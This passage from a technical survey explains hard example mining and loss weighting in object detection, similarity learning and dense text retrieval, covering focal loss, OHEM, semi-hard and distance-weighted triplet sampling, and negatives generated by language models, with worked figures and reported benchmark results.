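Here α_t is α for objects and 1 − α for background, and γ sets how quickly the weight of easy examples falls. With γ = 0 the formula is ordinary weighted cross-entropy. For the batch above, leaving out α_t, the totals are:

| Examples | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 easy, p_t = 0.99 | 1,005 | 10.1 | 0.10 |
| 100 hard, p_t = 0.1 | 230 | 207 | 187 |

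At γ = 2, the value that worked best, focal loss is 100 times lower than cross-entropy for an example with p_t = 0.9 and at most four times lower for any example with p_t below 0.5.

Training follows gradients, so the same sum can be repeated for them. With cross-entropy, the gradient at the output has size 1 − p_t, which adds up to 1,000 for the easy boxes and 90 for the hard ones. With focal loss at γ = 2, the size is (1 − p_t)²(1 − p_t − 2p_t log p_t), and the totals become about 0.3 and 110. Each hard example has a slightly larger gradient than before, 1.10 instead of 0.90. These totals add up sizes, and gradients from different boxes can partly cancel inside the network, but the balance between the two groups has clearly reversed.

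Lin and colleagues built a one-stage detector, RetinaNet, to test focal loss. It computes feature maps at several resolutions, places nine anchor boxes at each position, and uses one small network to classify the boxes and another to correct their positions. They apply the loss to all of the roughly 100,000 boxes and divide the total by the number matched to an object, because the others contribute almost nothing.

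Lin and colleagues also changed the starting bias of the classifier's last layer. A new network normally gives every output a probability near 0.5, so millions of background outputs each start with a loss of about 0.69, and together they destabilise training. Setting the bias to −log((1 − π)/π) makes every initial probability equal to π. Lin and colleagues used π = 0.01, for a bias of −4.6. The table shows the effect of each change on COCO with a ResNet-50 network.

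| Loss | Starting probability | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | training diverged |
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 30.2 |
| Cross-entropy, α = 0.75 | 0.01 | 31.1 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2, α = 0.25 | 0.01 | 34.0 |

With the new initialisation alone, a training run that had failed produced a detector with 30.2 AP. Focal loss raised this by 3.8 points to 34.0, while class weighting alone would have added 0.9. AP did not depend much on the exact form of the loss. It was 32.9 at γ = 0.5 and 32.2 at γ = 5, and a different formula that also gave little loss to well-classified examples reached 33.9. The number of anchor boxes mattered about as much as the loss, since using one per position instead of nine lowered AP from 34.0 to 30.3 with focal loss.

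Lin and colleagues also examined how a trained model's loss was spread across about 10 million background boxes and 100,000 object boxes. The hardest fifth of the object boxes accounted for roughly half of the object loss, and raising γ changed this only a little. Among the background boxes, setting γ to 2 moved the vast majority of the loss onto a small fraction of them. So in practice focal loss mainly focuses training on hard negatives, as bootstrapping did.

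"Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection" compared focal loss with OHEM in a larger RetinaNet. Focal loss scored 36.0 AP, and the best of nine OHEM settings scored 32.8. Enforcing SSD's ratio of one object to three background boxes lowered the OHEM score to 31.1, and larger batches lowered it too. OHEM discards easy examples entirely, whereas focal loss lets each one contribute a little to the loss. OHEM was also designed to pick 128 regions out of 4,000 after a proposal stage had removed the easiest background. Picking 128 out of 100,000 is a different task, so the result doesn't show that focal loss would beat OHEM in a two-stage detector.

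RetinaNet's best-known score was 39.1 AP, against 36.8 for the strongest two-stage detector in the comparison, but this RetinaNet used larger images and 1.5 times as much training. In a closer comparison, a RetinaNet using smaller images matched the accuracy of a Faster R-CNN with the same underlying network, and took 122 milliseconds per image where the Faster R-CNN took 172.

### Doubts about the hardest examples

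Statisticians have long used robust losses, which reduce the influence of examples with very large errors in case they are outliers. Lin and colleagues note that focal loss does the opposite. This is a risk wherever annotators have missed objects, as in R-CNN's ImageNet training images. Several methods from 2018 and 2019 therefore use criteria other than high loss to decide which regions matter. *Imbalance Problems in Object Detection* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2019) reviews them.

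The gradient harmonising mechanism divides each example's weight by the number of examples with gradients of similar size. Its designers observed that detectors produce many examples with small gradients, few with medium ones and a considerable number with very large ones, which they considered outliers. Suppose a batch of 1,000 contains 900 easy examples, 20 of medium difficulty and 80 very hard ones. If the weight is the batch size divided by the size of the group, an easy example gets 1.1, a medium one 50 and a very hard one 12.5, whereas focal loss would give the very hard examples the most weight.

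IoU-balanced sampling, part of a detector called Libra R-CNN, judges the difficulty of background regions by their overlap (IoU) with labelled objects rather than by their loss. More than 60% of hard negatives have an IoU above 0.05, but random sampling takes only about 30% of its background from such regions. The method divides the IoU range for background into three equal intervals and draws the same number of regions from each. If the intervals hold 900, 60 and 40 regions and the batch needs 96, it draws 32 from each, where random sampling would draw about 86, 6 and 4. This avoids the extra pass that OHEM needs to compute every loss, and an unlabelled dog far from any labelled object is no more likely to be drawn than other regions in its interval.

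Prime sample attention (PISA) ranks background regions by how strongly the detector mistakes them for objects, much as mining does, but it ranks object regions by IoU, so the best-placed boxes get the most weight. The reasoning is that AP is higher when the detector's most confident box is accurately placed, and that a box covering barely half of a dog is a poor training example even if its loss is high.

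Oksuz and colleagues compared the methods on six invented boxes. The table shows which boxes OHEM would choose if it needed one object and two background regions, and the weights that focal loss with γ = 1 and a simple setting of PISA would give the boxes.

| Box | IoU | p_t | Chosen by OHEM | Focal loss weight | PISA weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.95 | 0.8 | no | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Object | 0.55 | 0.2 | yes | 0.8 | 0.75 |
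| Background | 0.35 | 0.1 | yes | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Background | 0.15 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Background | 0.06 | 0.6 | no | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Background | 0.00 | 1.0 | no | 0.0 | 0.25 |

The other methods give roughly similar weights to background boxes but different weights to object boxes. Gradient harmonising differs from all of them by giving its largest weight, 1.2, to the background box at p_t = 0.6, and only 0.6 to the hardest and easiest boxes.

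*Generating Positive Bounding Boxes for Balanced Training of Object Detectors* (2019), by the same four researchers, tested which hard examples help. They trained Faster R-CNN on COCO with every combination of random and hard sampling for objects and background. Random sampling of both scored 34.1 AP. Switching only the background to hard sampling raised this to 35.3, but hard sampling of objects lowered it to 31.0 with random background and 31.1 with hard background.

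Choosing hard objects can also help. The researchers trained on artificial boxes around the objects in VOC 2007 and controlled how closely the boxes overlapped them. Choosing the hardest of these boxes raised mAP by 2.1 and 0.9 points for two mixtures of overlaps and made little or no difference for two others. The effect of mining objects therefore depends on which boxes are available. Other work tried to create new hard regions with an adversarial method that hides parts of an object from the detector.

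### Training on everything with plain cross-entropy

Detectors may not need more emphasis on hard examples than cross-entropy already gives them. In *Is Heuristic Sampling Necessary in Training Deep Object Detectors?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) argued that imbalance hurts training by making the classification gradient the wrong size, and that mining and focal loss help mainly by correcting its size.

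Their analysis concerns the start of training, when the network gives roughly the same probability p to every output. If N_f outputs are positive and N_b are negative, the size of the classification gradient is proportional to

| N_f / p − N_b / (1 − p) |

With p = 0.5, a batch with three negatives per positive gives 4N_f, while one with 80,000 negatives per positive, as on COCO, gives about 160,000N_f. A gradient this large can wreck the network within a few steps. It also swamps the gradient from the detector's other task, correcting box positions.

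With Lin and colleagues' settings, focal loss happens to nearly correct this imbalance. At the start of training it gives a positive output roughly 100,000 times the weight of a negative one, and there are about 80,000 negatives for every positive. Focal loss may therefore succeed because of its effect on the overall size of the gradient, rather than its extra attention to hard examples.

Dividing the loss by a large constant is not enough on its own, because the network quickly learns to give every output a low probability. The gradient then shrinks, and the constant is too large for the rest of training. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training RetinaNet on COCO with plain cross-entropy, varying the starting probability and a constant multiplier on the classification loss. Most runs with a large multiplier diverged. A multiplier of 0.01 gave at most 26.8 AP, and 0.001 gave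 1.6. But a starting probability of 0.00001 with a multiplier of 0.1 reached 36.3 AP, almost the same as focal loss at 36.4.

That combination worked because its starting loss is close to that of focal loss. Per matched box, focal loss begins at about 1.19 and the successful combination at 1.23, whereas plain cross-entropy with a starting probability of 0.01 begins at about 809 (−log 0.01 + 80,000 × 0.01005). Lin and colleagues had trained RetinaNet with cross-entropy from a starting probability of 0.01, but training diverged for Chen and colleagues with the same setting, so stability probably depends on other details of the training code too.

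To avoid searching for these two numbers, Chen and colleagues calculate them from the data and the current loss:

- **Starting probability.** They choose the π that minimises the initial loss. The loss per positive output is −log π − (N/N_f − 1) log(1 − π), where N is the total number of outputs. Setting its derivative to zero gives π = N_f/N, the actual share of positives, which is about 0.00001 on COCO.
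- **Loss scaling.** At every step they multiply the classification loss by the ratio of the box-position loss to the classification loss, treating this ratio as a constant when computing gradients. A learned factor then adjusts the balance. The position loss is a useful reference because it covers only boxes matched to objects, so the amount of background hardly affects it.

With these two changes, every region counts equally in the loss, and Chen and colleagues call the method sampling-free. On COCO it raised RetinaNet from 36.4 to 37.0 AP and FCOS, a one-stage detector that uses points instead of anchor boxes, from 37.1 to 37.6. Faster R-CNN rose from 36.8 to 38.4, but each training step took 184 milliseconds instead of 172.

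Even with plain cross-entropy, the gradient at the output is larger for an example that the model gets badly wrong. Chen and colleagues' result is evidence against adding a further preference for hard examples, but not evidence that detectors can be trained without addressing the imbalance. Without focal loss, training failed unless they made both of their changes. They conclude that something has to control the classification gradient, and that mining and focal loss are two of several ways to do so.

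Faster R-CNN's larger gain of 1.6 points also depended on training on every candidate. With the new starting probability and loss scaling but the usual random sampling, its AP stayed at 36.8. Chen and colleagues suggest that random sampling wastes most of the background, which fits the 2016 experiment in which a larger batch gave part of OHEM's gain without any mining.

They also collected the improvements that other methods had reported on COCO. The baselines differ because the results come from different software, so the gains over those baselines are easier to compare than the final scores.

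| Method | Detector | Baseline AP | AP with method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHEM | Faster R-CNN | 36.4 | 36.6 |
| IoU-balanced sampling | Faster R-CNN | 36.4 | 36.8 |
| Gradient harmonising | RetinaNet | 35.6 | 35.8 |
| PISA's reweighting | Faster R-CNN | 36.4 | 37.9 |
| Sampling-free | RetinaNet | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| Sampling-free | Faster R-CNN | 36.8 | 38.4 |

In 2016, OHEM improved results by 2.7 points on VOC 2007 and 2.9 on COCO, but its gain later shrank to 0.2. The network, the proposals and the training schedule had all improved in the meantime, so the comparison can't show which change reduced OHEM's benefit. The damage from mining hard objects is one likely reason the remaining gain was so small.

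Another way to avoid sampling is to change the task from classification to ranking. In *Towards Accurate One-Stage Object Detection with AP-Loss*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) note that a detector can achieve very high classification accuracy by calling almost everything background, so they train on 1 − AP instead. Each object box gets a score, the share of boxes ranked at or above it that are objects, and AP is the average of these scores. If the only three objects rank first, second and fifth, their scores are 1, 1 and 3/5, so AP is 0.87 and the loss is 0.13. Adding 100,000 background boxes at the bottom of the ranking changes neither the AP nor the loss. The loss changes only when boxes swap places in the ranking, so it has no useful gradient, and they replaced the gradient with an update proportional to the error in each pair of boxes. Under this loss, a hard negative is a background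 box that outranks an object, whatever its own loss.

### Smaller and stranger datasets

Most of this evidence comes from COCO and PASCAL VOC, which have thousands of images and many large objects. *A Systematic Study of the Foreground-Background Imbalance Problem in Deep Learning* (Gu, Konz and colleagues, 2023) compared nine detectors in more than 4,000 training runs on other data: photographs with balloons of controlled size and number pasted in, small subsets of COCO, aerial images from drones, and breast scans with tumours. The detectors included OHEM, Libra R-CNN, PISA, focal loss and gradient harmonising, but not the sampling-free method.

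The amount of data had the largest effect on whether the choice of method mattered. With 50 training images, each containing one balloon, the better group of detectors (PISA, YOLO, OHEM and Libra R-CNN) averaged about twice the mAP of the rest. With 500 images, all of them performed similarly except SSD. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the number of object examples, because sampling rules can remove background but can't add objects, and a large dataset has enough objects for almost any rule to work.

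Libra R-CNN and PISA did best overall. On small datasets, results for focal loss and its relatives varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, so Gu and colleagues advise training several times and keeping the best model. The ranking partly reflects other differences between the detectors. Libra R-CNN and PISA have proposal stages, which focal loss, gradient harmonising and SSD lack, and several of the detectors use different underlying networks.

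The breast scans allow two fairer comparisons, and they are a severe test because only 274 of the 5,610 images contain a tumour. With the same underlying network, Faster R-CNN scored 14.9 mAP with random sampling and 17.4 with OHEM, the best result of all nine detectors. RetinaNet scored 8.6 with focal loss and 15.6 with gradient harmonising, which gives the hardest examples less weight than focal loss does. The same change had added only 0.2 points on COCO. With only a few hundred tumours, each wrong label is also a larger share of the training signal.

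### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

In *Foreground-Background Imbalance Problem in Deep Object Detectors* (2020), several of the researchers behind the sampling-free method suggested that the imbalance comes from the huge number of candidates and might disappear in a detector that considered only a few. DETR, which Facebook researchers released the same year, is close to such a detector. It predicts 100 boxes per image and matches each object to exactly one of them. Most of the boxes still match no object, so DETR divides the loss weight of the "no object" class by ten.

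Later detectors of this type use a few hundred predictions and have mostly returned to focal-style losses. RT-DETR and D-FINE use varifocal loss, which keeps focal loss's factor for unmatched predictions but weights matched ones by their overlap with the object, as PISA does. DEIM, from 2025, modifies that loss so that poorly placed matches count for more. Ultralytics' YOLO detectors, including YOLO26 from 2026, use neither mining nor focal loss by default. They apply cross-entropy to every candidate, start the classifier at a low probability and scale the total by the quality of the matched boxes, which is close to the recipe Chen, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2019.

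## 2015 to 2026: hard negatives in face recognition, similarity learning and text search

A detector has a fixed list of classes, but a face recognition system has to compare people who were not in its training set. Similarity learning therefore trains a network to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a point in space. Training moves the points for images of the same person closer together and those for different people further apart. The system then measures the distance between two photographs' points to decide whether they show the same person. Many text search systems work the same way, with questions and passages in place of faces.

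The sampling-free detectors of 2019 could train on every candidate box, but similarity learning has too many examples for that. Its examples are pairs or triples of items, and a million images form about 500 billion pairs. Most pairs of faces from different people look nothing alike.

### The triplet loss and FaceNet's semi-hard rule

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained on triplets. Each triplet has an anchor item, a positive (another photograph of the same person) and a negative (a photograph of someone else). The network gives each image 128 numbers and scales them so that every embedding lies on a sphere of radius one. If D_ap is the distance from anchor to positive and D_an the distance from anchor to negative, the triplet loss is

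max(0, D_ap² − D_an² + α)

The margin α, which they set to 0.2, is the amount by which the negative's squared distance must exceed the positive's before the loss reaches zero. Suppose the positive is 0.8 from the anchor:

| Negative | Distance from anchor | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Near-double | 0.6 | 0.64 − 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.48 |
| Person with similar features | 0.9 | 0.64 − 0.81 + 0.2 = 0.03 |
| Unrelated stranger | 1.41 | 0 |

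The near-double is a hard negative in the strict sense, because the network places it closer to the anchor than the positive is. Schroff and colleagues call the person with similar features a semi-hard negative, meaning one that is further from the anchor than the positive is but still inside the margin. Here that means a distance between 0.8 and 0.92.

For each pair of anchor and positive, the rule picks the nearest negative that is further from the anchor than the positive is. If the batch has no such negative, a common version takes the furthest one, as *Deep Metric Learning via Facility Location* (2016) describes.

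The rule needs large batches, since a small one may contain no useful negative for a given pair. FaceNet used about 1,800 images at a time, with around 40 of each person to provide enough positives, plus some random faces. That was too many for the memory of a typical GPU of the time, so Schroff and colleagues trained on a cluster of CPUs for 1,000 to 2,000 hours. FaceNet reached 99.63% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, the standard face verification test. But it also trained on 100 to 200 million images of about 8 million people, so the score doesn't show how much the mining contributed.

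### Why the hardest negatives collapse training

Schroff and colleagues avoided the hardest negatives for two reasons. Searching the whole training set for them would mostly turn up mislabelled and badly photographed faces. Early in training, the hardest negatives could also make the network collapse, giving every image the same embedding.

Collapse can reduce the loss on some triplets. In a collapsed network every distance is zero, so every triplet has a loss of exactly α, or 0.2. Collapsing would therefore reduce the loss for the near-double in the table, which is 0.48, and increase it for the person with similar features, which is 0.03. More generally, if all distances are multiplied by s, the loss of an active triplet becomes s²(D_ap² − D_an²) + α. As s shrinks, this falls if the negative is closer than the positive and rises if it is further away. Shrinking all distances therefore never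 lowers the loss of a semi-hard triplet.

Wu, Manmatha and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning*, used geometry to explain the failure of both random and very hard negatives. For points spread evenly over a unit sphere in n dimensions, the density of pairwise distances is

q(d) ∝ d^(n−2) (1 − d²/4)^((n−3)/2)

For large n this is close to a bell curve centred on √2, about 1.41, with a standard deviation of 1/√(2n). With 128 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.06, so about 95% of random pairs are between 1.29 and 1.54 apart. A typical negative therefore gives zero loss unless the positive is more than about 1.34 from the anchor, which is nearly as far away as the negative.

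If points were spread evenly, fewer than one in a billion would fall inside the margin for the triplet above. Semi-hard negatives exist only because a network places similar-looking examples near each other, and random sampling rarely finds them.

Negatives very close to the anchor have informative losses but unreliable gradients. The gradient pushes a negative along the line joining it to the anchor, and embeddings shift a little at every training step. A sideways shift of 0.1 turns this line by about 6 degrees if the negative is 0.9 away, but by 45 degrees if it is 0.1 away, so a very close negative is pushed in a nearly arbitrary direction.

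Squaring the distances makes this worse, because the gradient of D² has size 2D. A positive at a distance of 0.8 pulls with a force of 1.6, while a negative at 0.1 pushes back with only 0.2, so the points drift together. Wu and colleagues instead used plain distances, whose gradients always have length one.

### Distance-weighted sampling

Wu and colleagues also replaced the semi-hard rule. Semi-hard negatives come from a narrow band, and as training succeeds the band empties and progress stalls. They instead draw negative n for anchor a with probability proportional to

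min(λ, 1/q(D_an))

Dividing by the density q cancels the crowding around 1.41, so the sampled negatives are spread across all distances. The cap λ limits the weight of the closest negatives. In 128 dimensions, a negative at distance 1.2 has about 190 times the weight of one at 1.41, and without the cap, one at 1.0 would have about 90 million times the weight. A single close negative would then be drawn almost every time, and the method would go back to mining the hardest negatives.

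Wu and colleagues compared the sampling rules on Stanford Online Products, about 120,000 photographs of 22,634 products. The score is Recall@1, the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour shows the same product. The contrastive loss works on pairs, pulling positives towards distance zero and pushing negatives beyond a fixed threshold. Wu and colleagues' margin loss also works on pairs, but it learns the threshold and stops pulling positives together once they are close enough.

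| Loss | Random | Semi-hard | Distance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 30.1 | 49.4 | 39.2 |
| Triplet, squared distances | – | 49.7 | 53.4 |
| Triplet, plain distances | – | 47.4 | 54.5 |
| Margin | 37.5 | 61.0 | 61.7 |

With semi-hard sampling, the contrastive loss nearly matched the triplet loss. Much of the triplet loss's reputation therefore came from the sampling used with it. Distance weighting hurt only the contrastive loss, and Wu and colleagues say they could not find good settings for that combination.

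These networks started from random weights. Pretraining on ImageNet raised the best score from 61.7 to 72.7, a larger gain than switching from semi-hard sampling to distance weighting gave with any loss.

Mining adds very little time here, because the network has to embed every image in the batch anyway and comparing the embeddings takes little computation. A training step on 120 images took 0.55 seconds, and distance-weighted sampling added 0.004 seconds, whereas online hard example mining had nearly doubled the time per step in Fast R-CNN. On faces, the margin loss with distance weighting was more accurate than the triplet loss with semi-hard sampling and also converged faster.

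### Batch-hard mining and a repaired loss

Hermans, Beyer and Leibe proposed batch-hard mining in 2017 for person re-identification, the task of recognising the same pedestrian on different cameras. Each batch contains P people with K images each. Every image serves as an anchor once, with the furthest image of the same person as its positive and the nearest image of anyone else as its negative. With 18 people and 4 images each, this selects 72 of 14,688 possible triplets. Each negative is the hardest of only 68 candidates, so it is usually only moderately hard for the dataset as a whole, and a mislabelled image can harm training only in the batches that include it. *MassFace* (2019), which builds its batches in the same way for face recognition, reports that mining within the batch improved the triplet loss.

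Training can still collapse when the hardest negatives are drawn from a small batch. If images within a class vary a lot, the nearest of 68 negatives may be closer to the anchor than a random positive is. Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, found that mining the hardest negative in each batch caused training to collapse on datasets of birds, cars and hotel rooms, where such triplets are common at the start of training.

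They traced the problem to two causes. They measured similarity by S, the dot product of two embeddings on the unit sphere. S is 1 for identical points, and in general S = 1 − D²/2, where D is the Euclidean distance between the points.

The scaling step cancels much of the push on a close negative. The gradient moves the negative directly away from the anchor's vector, and scaling then puts it back on the sphere. Suppose the anchor is at (1, 0) and the negative is at an angle of 10 degrees to it. Subtracting a tenth of the anchor from the negative mostly shortens the negative, so after scaling the angle is only 11.1 degrees. The same step moves a negative at 90 degrees to 95.7 degrees.

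The other cause is that all embeddings come from the same weights. A change that draws the anchor towards its positive also moves anything that looks like the anchor, including a hard negative. Xuan and colleagues call this entanglement. In their model, the change in the anchor-positive similarity S_ap includes a share of the change in the anchor-negative similarity S_an, and vice versa, in proportion to S_ap × S_an. When both similarities are high, the model predicts that the negative moves towards the anchor. In their plots of real triplets during training, every pair's similarity also drifts towards 1.

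They drop the positive whenever the negative is more similar to the anchor. The loss is then λS_an, with λ = 1, so its gradient only pushes the anchor and the negative apart. In the earlier example, the near-double has a similarity of 0.82 and the positive 0.68, so training ignores the positive and pushes the near-double away. The usual triplet loss applies to the person with similar features, whose similarity is 0.595.

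| Dataset | Recall@1, semi-hard | Recall@1, hardest negatives with the new loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels-50K (hotel rooms) | 18.8 | 29.2 |
| CARS196 (car models) | 67.9 | 73.4 |
| CUB200 (bird species) | 56.7 | 57.7 |
| Stanford Online Products | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| In-shop (clothing) | 90.6 | 90.9 |

Xuan and colleagues link the size of the gain to the share of triplets still in the wrong order late in training. That share was large for hotels and close to zero for clothing.

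The largest gain, on Hotels-50K, also comes from a different kind of test. The system looks up each test photograph among the training images, so the network was trained on other pictures of the right hotel. The bird, car and product benchmarks test only on classes that were absent from training, and gains on them range from 0.9 to 5.5 points.

### What mining adds on unseen classes

Testing on unseen classes falls between in-distribution and out-of-distribution testing, because the photographs come from the same collection but every bird species or product is new. A network can do very well on its training classes by memorising them and still be of little use on new ones.

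In *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*, Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020) compared 14 losses using the same network, image processing and training length, and averaged the results over five runs. For the triplet loss, they also compared four ways of choosing negatives. In the table, "soft-hard" is a randomised version of hard mining, and the softmax row is an ordinary classifier with normalised embeddings, which uses no triplets.

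| Recall@1 | CUB200 | CARS196 | Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet network before training | 43.8 | 36.4 | 48.7 |
| Triplet, random | 58.5 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| Triplet, semi-hard | 60.1 | 72.5 | 73.6 |
| Triplet, soft-hard | 61.6 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Triplet, distance-weighted | 62.9 | 79.1 | 77.4 |
| Softmax classifier | 61.7 | 78.9 | 76.9 |

Mining clearly helps the triplet loss on unseen classes. Distance-weighted sampling beat random sampling by 4.4, 8.5 and 9.5 points, with standard deviations between runs mostly below 0.5. On Online Products it beat semi-hard sampling by 3.8 points, close to the 3.7 that Wu and colleagues measured with a network trained from scratch.

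But the softmax classifier came within 1.2 points of the best triplet result on all three datasets without any mining. A classifier compares each image with every class at every step, so it doesn't have to search for confusing classes. Mining seems mainly to repair a weakness of losses that compare only two or three images at a time. But a classifier is not always practical. For FaceNet's 8 million people, with 128 numbers per person, the classifier's last layer alone would have about a billion weights. In text search, there may be only passages and no classes to predict.

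Most of the 14 losses scored close together, although many of the papers that introduced them had claimed clear improvements. Changing weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, altered scores by up to 5% in relative terms, and larger images helped whatever the loss. Xuan and colleagues' semi-hard baseline scored 81.0 on Online Products, against 73.6 for the one in the table, but theirs used an embedding four times as long and differed in other ways. Researchers who compare a new mining rule with older published scores could easily mistake such differences in set-up for progress. Roth and colleagues cite *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), by Musgrave and colleagues, as concurrent work that also found the methods much more alike than the literature suggested.

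Roth and colleagues also found that, of the embedding properties they tested, the number of directions of the embedding space that the training data used best predicted accuracy on new classes. Networks that compressed the data into a few directions did worse, probably because they had discarded features useful only for new classes. Neither the distance between classes nor the spread within them predicted accuracy consistently.

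They tested this by randomly swapping the positive and the negative in some triplets, so that training sometimes pushed images of the same class apart. On CARS196, this raised the score with contrastive loss from 75.8 to 81.1 and with distance-weighted triplet loss from 79.1 to 81.2, though the triplet loss did not improve on Online Products. Xuan and colleagues' method may help for a similar reason, since it stops pulling some positives together. In their plots, it grouped cars of the same model less tightly than semi-hard mining did for models seen in training, but slightly more tightly for unseen models. Some of the benefit they attribute to hard negatives may therefore come from pulling positives together less.

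### Contrastive learning and false negatives

Most recent similarity training uses a loss that compares each anchor with many negatives at once. If s₊ is the similarity to the positive, s_i the similarity to negative i, and t a constant called the temperature, the loss is

−log( e^(s₊/t) / (e^(s₊/t) + Σ e^(s_i/t)) )

InfoNCE is the softmax cross-entropy of a classifier that has to pick out the positive. A negative with similarity s_i contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(s_i/t), where t is the temperature, so the loss already gives harder negatives more weight. At t = 0.02, a common value in text search, a negative with similarity 0.7 has about 148 (e⁵) times the weight of one with similarity 0.6. At t = 1, it has only 1.1 times the weight.

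Contrastive learning can work without labels. The positive is usually a second, differently cropped copy of the same image, and every other image in the batch counts as a negative. Some of these are false negatives, meaning they show the same kind of object as the anchor. If the data consist of ten equally common kinds of object, about a tenth of the negatives for a photograph of a dog are other dogs. These are also likely to be the negatives most similar to the anchor, so a method that selects hard negatives will tend to pick them first.

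*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson et al., 2021) weights each negative by e^(βs), where s is its similarity to the anchor and β sets how strongly training favours hard negatives. At β = 0 all negatives count equally. Suppose the anchor is a dog and 10% of the negatives are also dogs, with similarity 0.8 to the anchor, while the rest have similarity 0.2. The dogs then receive 10% of the weight at β = 0, 27% at β = 2 and 69% at β = 5. Raising β therefore also puts more weight on false negatives, which belong to the same class as the anchor.

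To correct for this, they estimate the false negatives' contribution and subtract it. In the example at β = 0, the average of e^s over all images is 1.322. Dogs make up a tenth of the images and average 2.226, so they contribute 0.223 to the overall average. Subtracting 0.223 and dividing by the remaining 0.9 gives 1.221, or e^0.2, which is the correct value for images that are not dogs. Because there are no labels, the method estimates the dogs' average from cropped copies of the anchor. It also needs an estimate of how common the anchor's class is, and a wrong estimate leaves some of the bias. For β above zero, they apply the same subtraction to the weighted averages.

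FaceNet's semi-hard rule was meant to prevent collapse, but it also gives some protection against false negatives. A photograph of the anchor's own person that is mislabelled as someone else will often be closer to the anchor than the positive is, and the rule then excludes it.

### Mining negatives for text search

A dense retriever is a network that embeds questions and passages separately and answers a question by returning the passages with the closest embeddings. The negatives that need the least computation are in-batch negatives, which are the correct passages for the other questions in the same batch. Most are about unrelated subjects. For a question about the side effects of ibuprofen, a passage about what ibuprofen is for is a better test than one about the Battle of Hastings, which is easy to separate from the question.

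Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), by Karpukhin and colleagues in 2020, finds hard negatives with BM25, a keyword method that scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving more credit for rare ones. DPR uses the highest-ranked passages other than the correct one. The search runs once, before training, and the negatives stay fixed. *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (2025) points out that these negatives are biased towards exact word matches. They leave out passages that confuse the network without sharing the question's vocabulary.

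ANCE, also from 2020, takes its negatives from the top results of the retriever being trained. This is bootstrapping again, and as in Fast R-CNN, the stored results go out of date during training. Re-embedding millions of passages after every step is impractical, so ANCE refreshes its index in a separate process while training continues, which leaves the index always slightly behind the model.

A better search for hard negatives also finds more false negatives, because annotators can't check every passage in a large collection and the retriever's top results may include several good answers that nobody marked. RocketQA removed candidates that were probably correct answers by using a cross-encoder, a network that reads the question and the passage together. A cross-encoder is more accurate than comparing two embeddings but too slow to search a whole collection. According to *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026),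 this filtering considerably improved results on MS MARCO, a large set of web search questions. Later work uses language models to relabel the training data or judge each candidate negative.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compared several sources of negatives in *SyNeg*. The score is nDCG@10, from 0 to 100, which is higher when a system places relevant documents nearer the top of its first ten results. The test sets cover financial questions (FiQA), scientific claims (SciFact), duplicate questions (Quora) and questions that need two documents to answer (HotpotQA). "BGE" means the top results from BGE, a strong existing retriever.

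| Negatives | FiQA | SciFact | Quora | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large before fine-tuning | 45.0 | 72.4 | 88.6 | 74.1 |
| Random | 39.5 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 69.9 |
| BM25 | 40.2 | 80.5 | 88.2 | 69.7 |
| ANCE | 41.1 | 80.4 | 88.6 | 70.5 |
| BGE | 42.8 | 81.1 | 88.8 | 70.9 |

BGE's negatives beat random ones on every dataset, by between 1.0 and 3.3 points. But if all the rows start from BGE-large, as Li and colleagues' own method does, comparison with the first row shows that fine-tuning with mined negatives made the model worse on FiQA and HotpotQA. Mining there recovered only part of what fine-tuning with random negatives had lost. On SciFact, fine-tuning with mined negatives gained 8.7 points, but random negatives alone gained 7.4.

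### Negatives written by language models

Mining can return only passages that exist in the collection, and for some questions none of them is a convincing wrong answer. Since 2024, several groups have asked language models to write the negatives instead. As with any generated example, the label then needs checking. (Other researchers synthesise negatives directly in the embedding space.)

Li and colleagues gave a language model a question and its correct passage and asked for passages on the same topic that seem to answer the question but don't. They randomised the subject area, reading level and length in the prompt to avoid repetitive results, and had the model write out its reasoning first. Training on the generated negatives alone gave 41.3 on FiQA and 85.0 on Quora, lower than BGE-large scored before fine-tuning. Mixing one generated negative per question with retrieved ones gave the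 best scores in the table on FiQA (48.2), Quora (89.3), SciFact (82.4) and HotpotQA (75.0).

Li and colleagues suggest that written negatives are too hard to learn from alone. On SciFact, mixing the two kinds of negatives for each question gave a gradient variance of 155 in the first epoch, against 189 when they pooled the two datasets. The best ratio was about 0.7 written negatives per positive, and a higher ratio lowered the score. They fine-tuned and tested on the same datasets, so these gains are in-distribution.

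Negatives written by language models led to worse results than mined ones when the trained model was tested on other domains. Sinha (2025), in *Don't Retrieve, Generate*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 10,000 examples from MS MARCO and tested it on ten datasets from other sources, including medicine, finance and science. The negatives came from BM25, from a neural ranking model or from one of four open language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Average nDCG@10, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.359 with BM25, 0.366 with the neural ranker and 0.292 with the negatives from all four language models together. Adding written negatives to mined ones also lowered the average, to 0.355 for the best mixture.

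Sinha's explanation is that the model-written passages were too similar to the correct ones. Their similarity scores cluster near the maximum, while those of mined negatives vary widely. Some may be false negatives, meaning they do answer the question, but Sinha did not have anyone check them. Sinha also concludes that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote better negatives than a 30-billion-parameter one. The score behind this conclusion is doubtful, because seven of the ten results for the smaller model's negatives are identical to the results for those same negatives mixed with BM25's.

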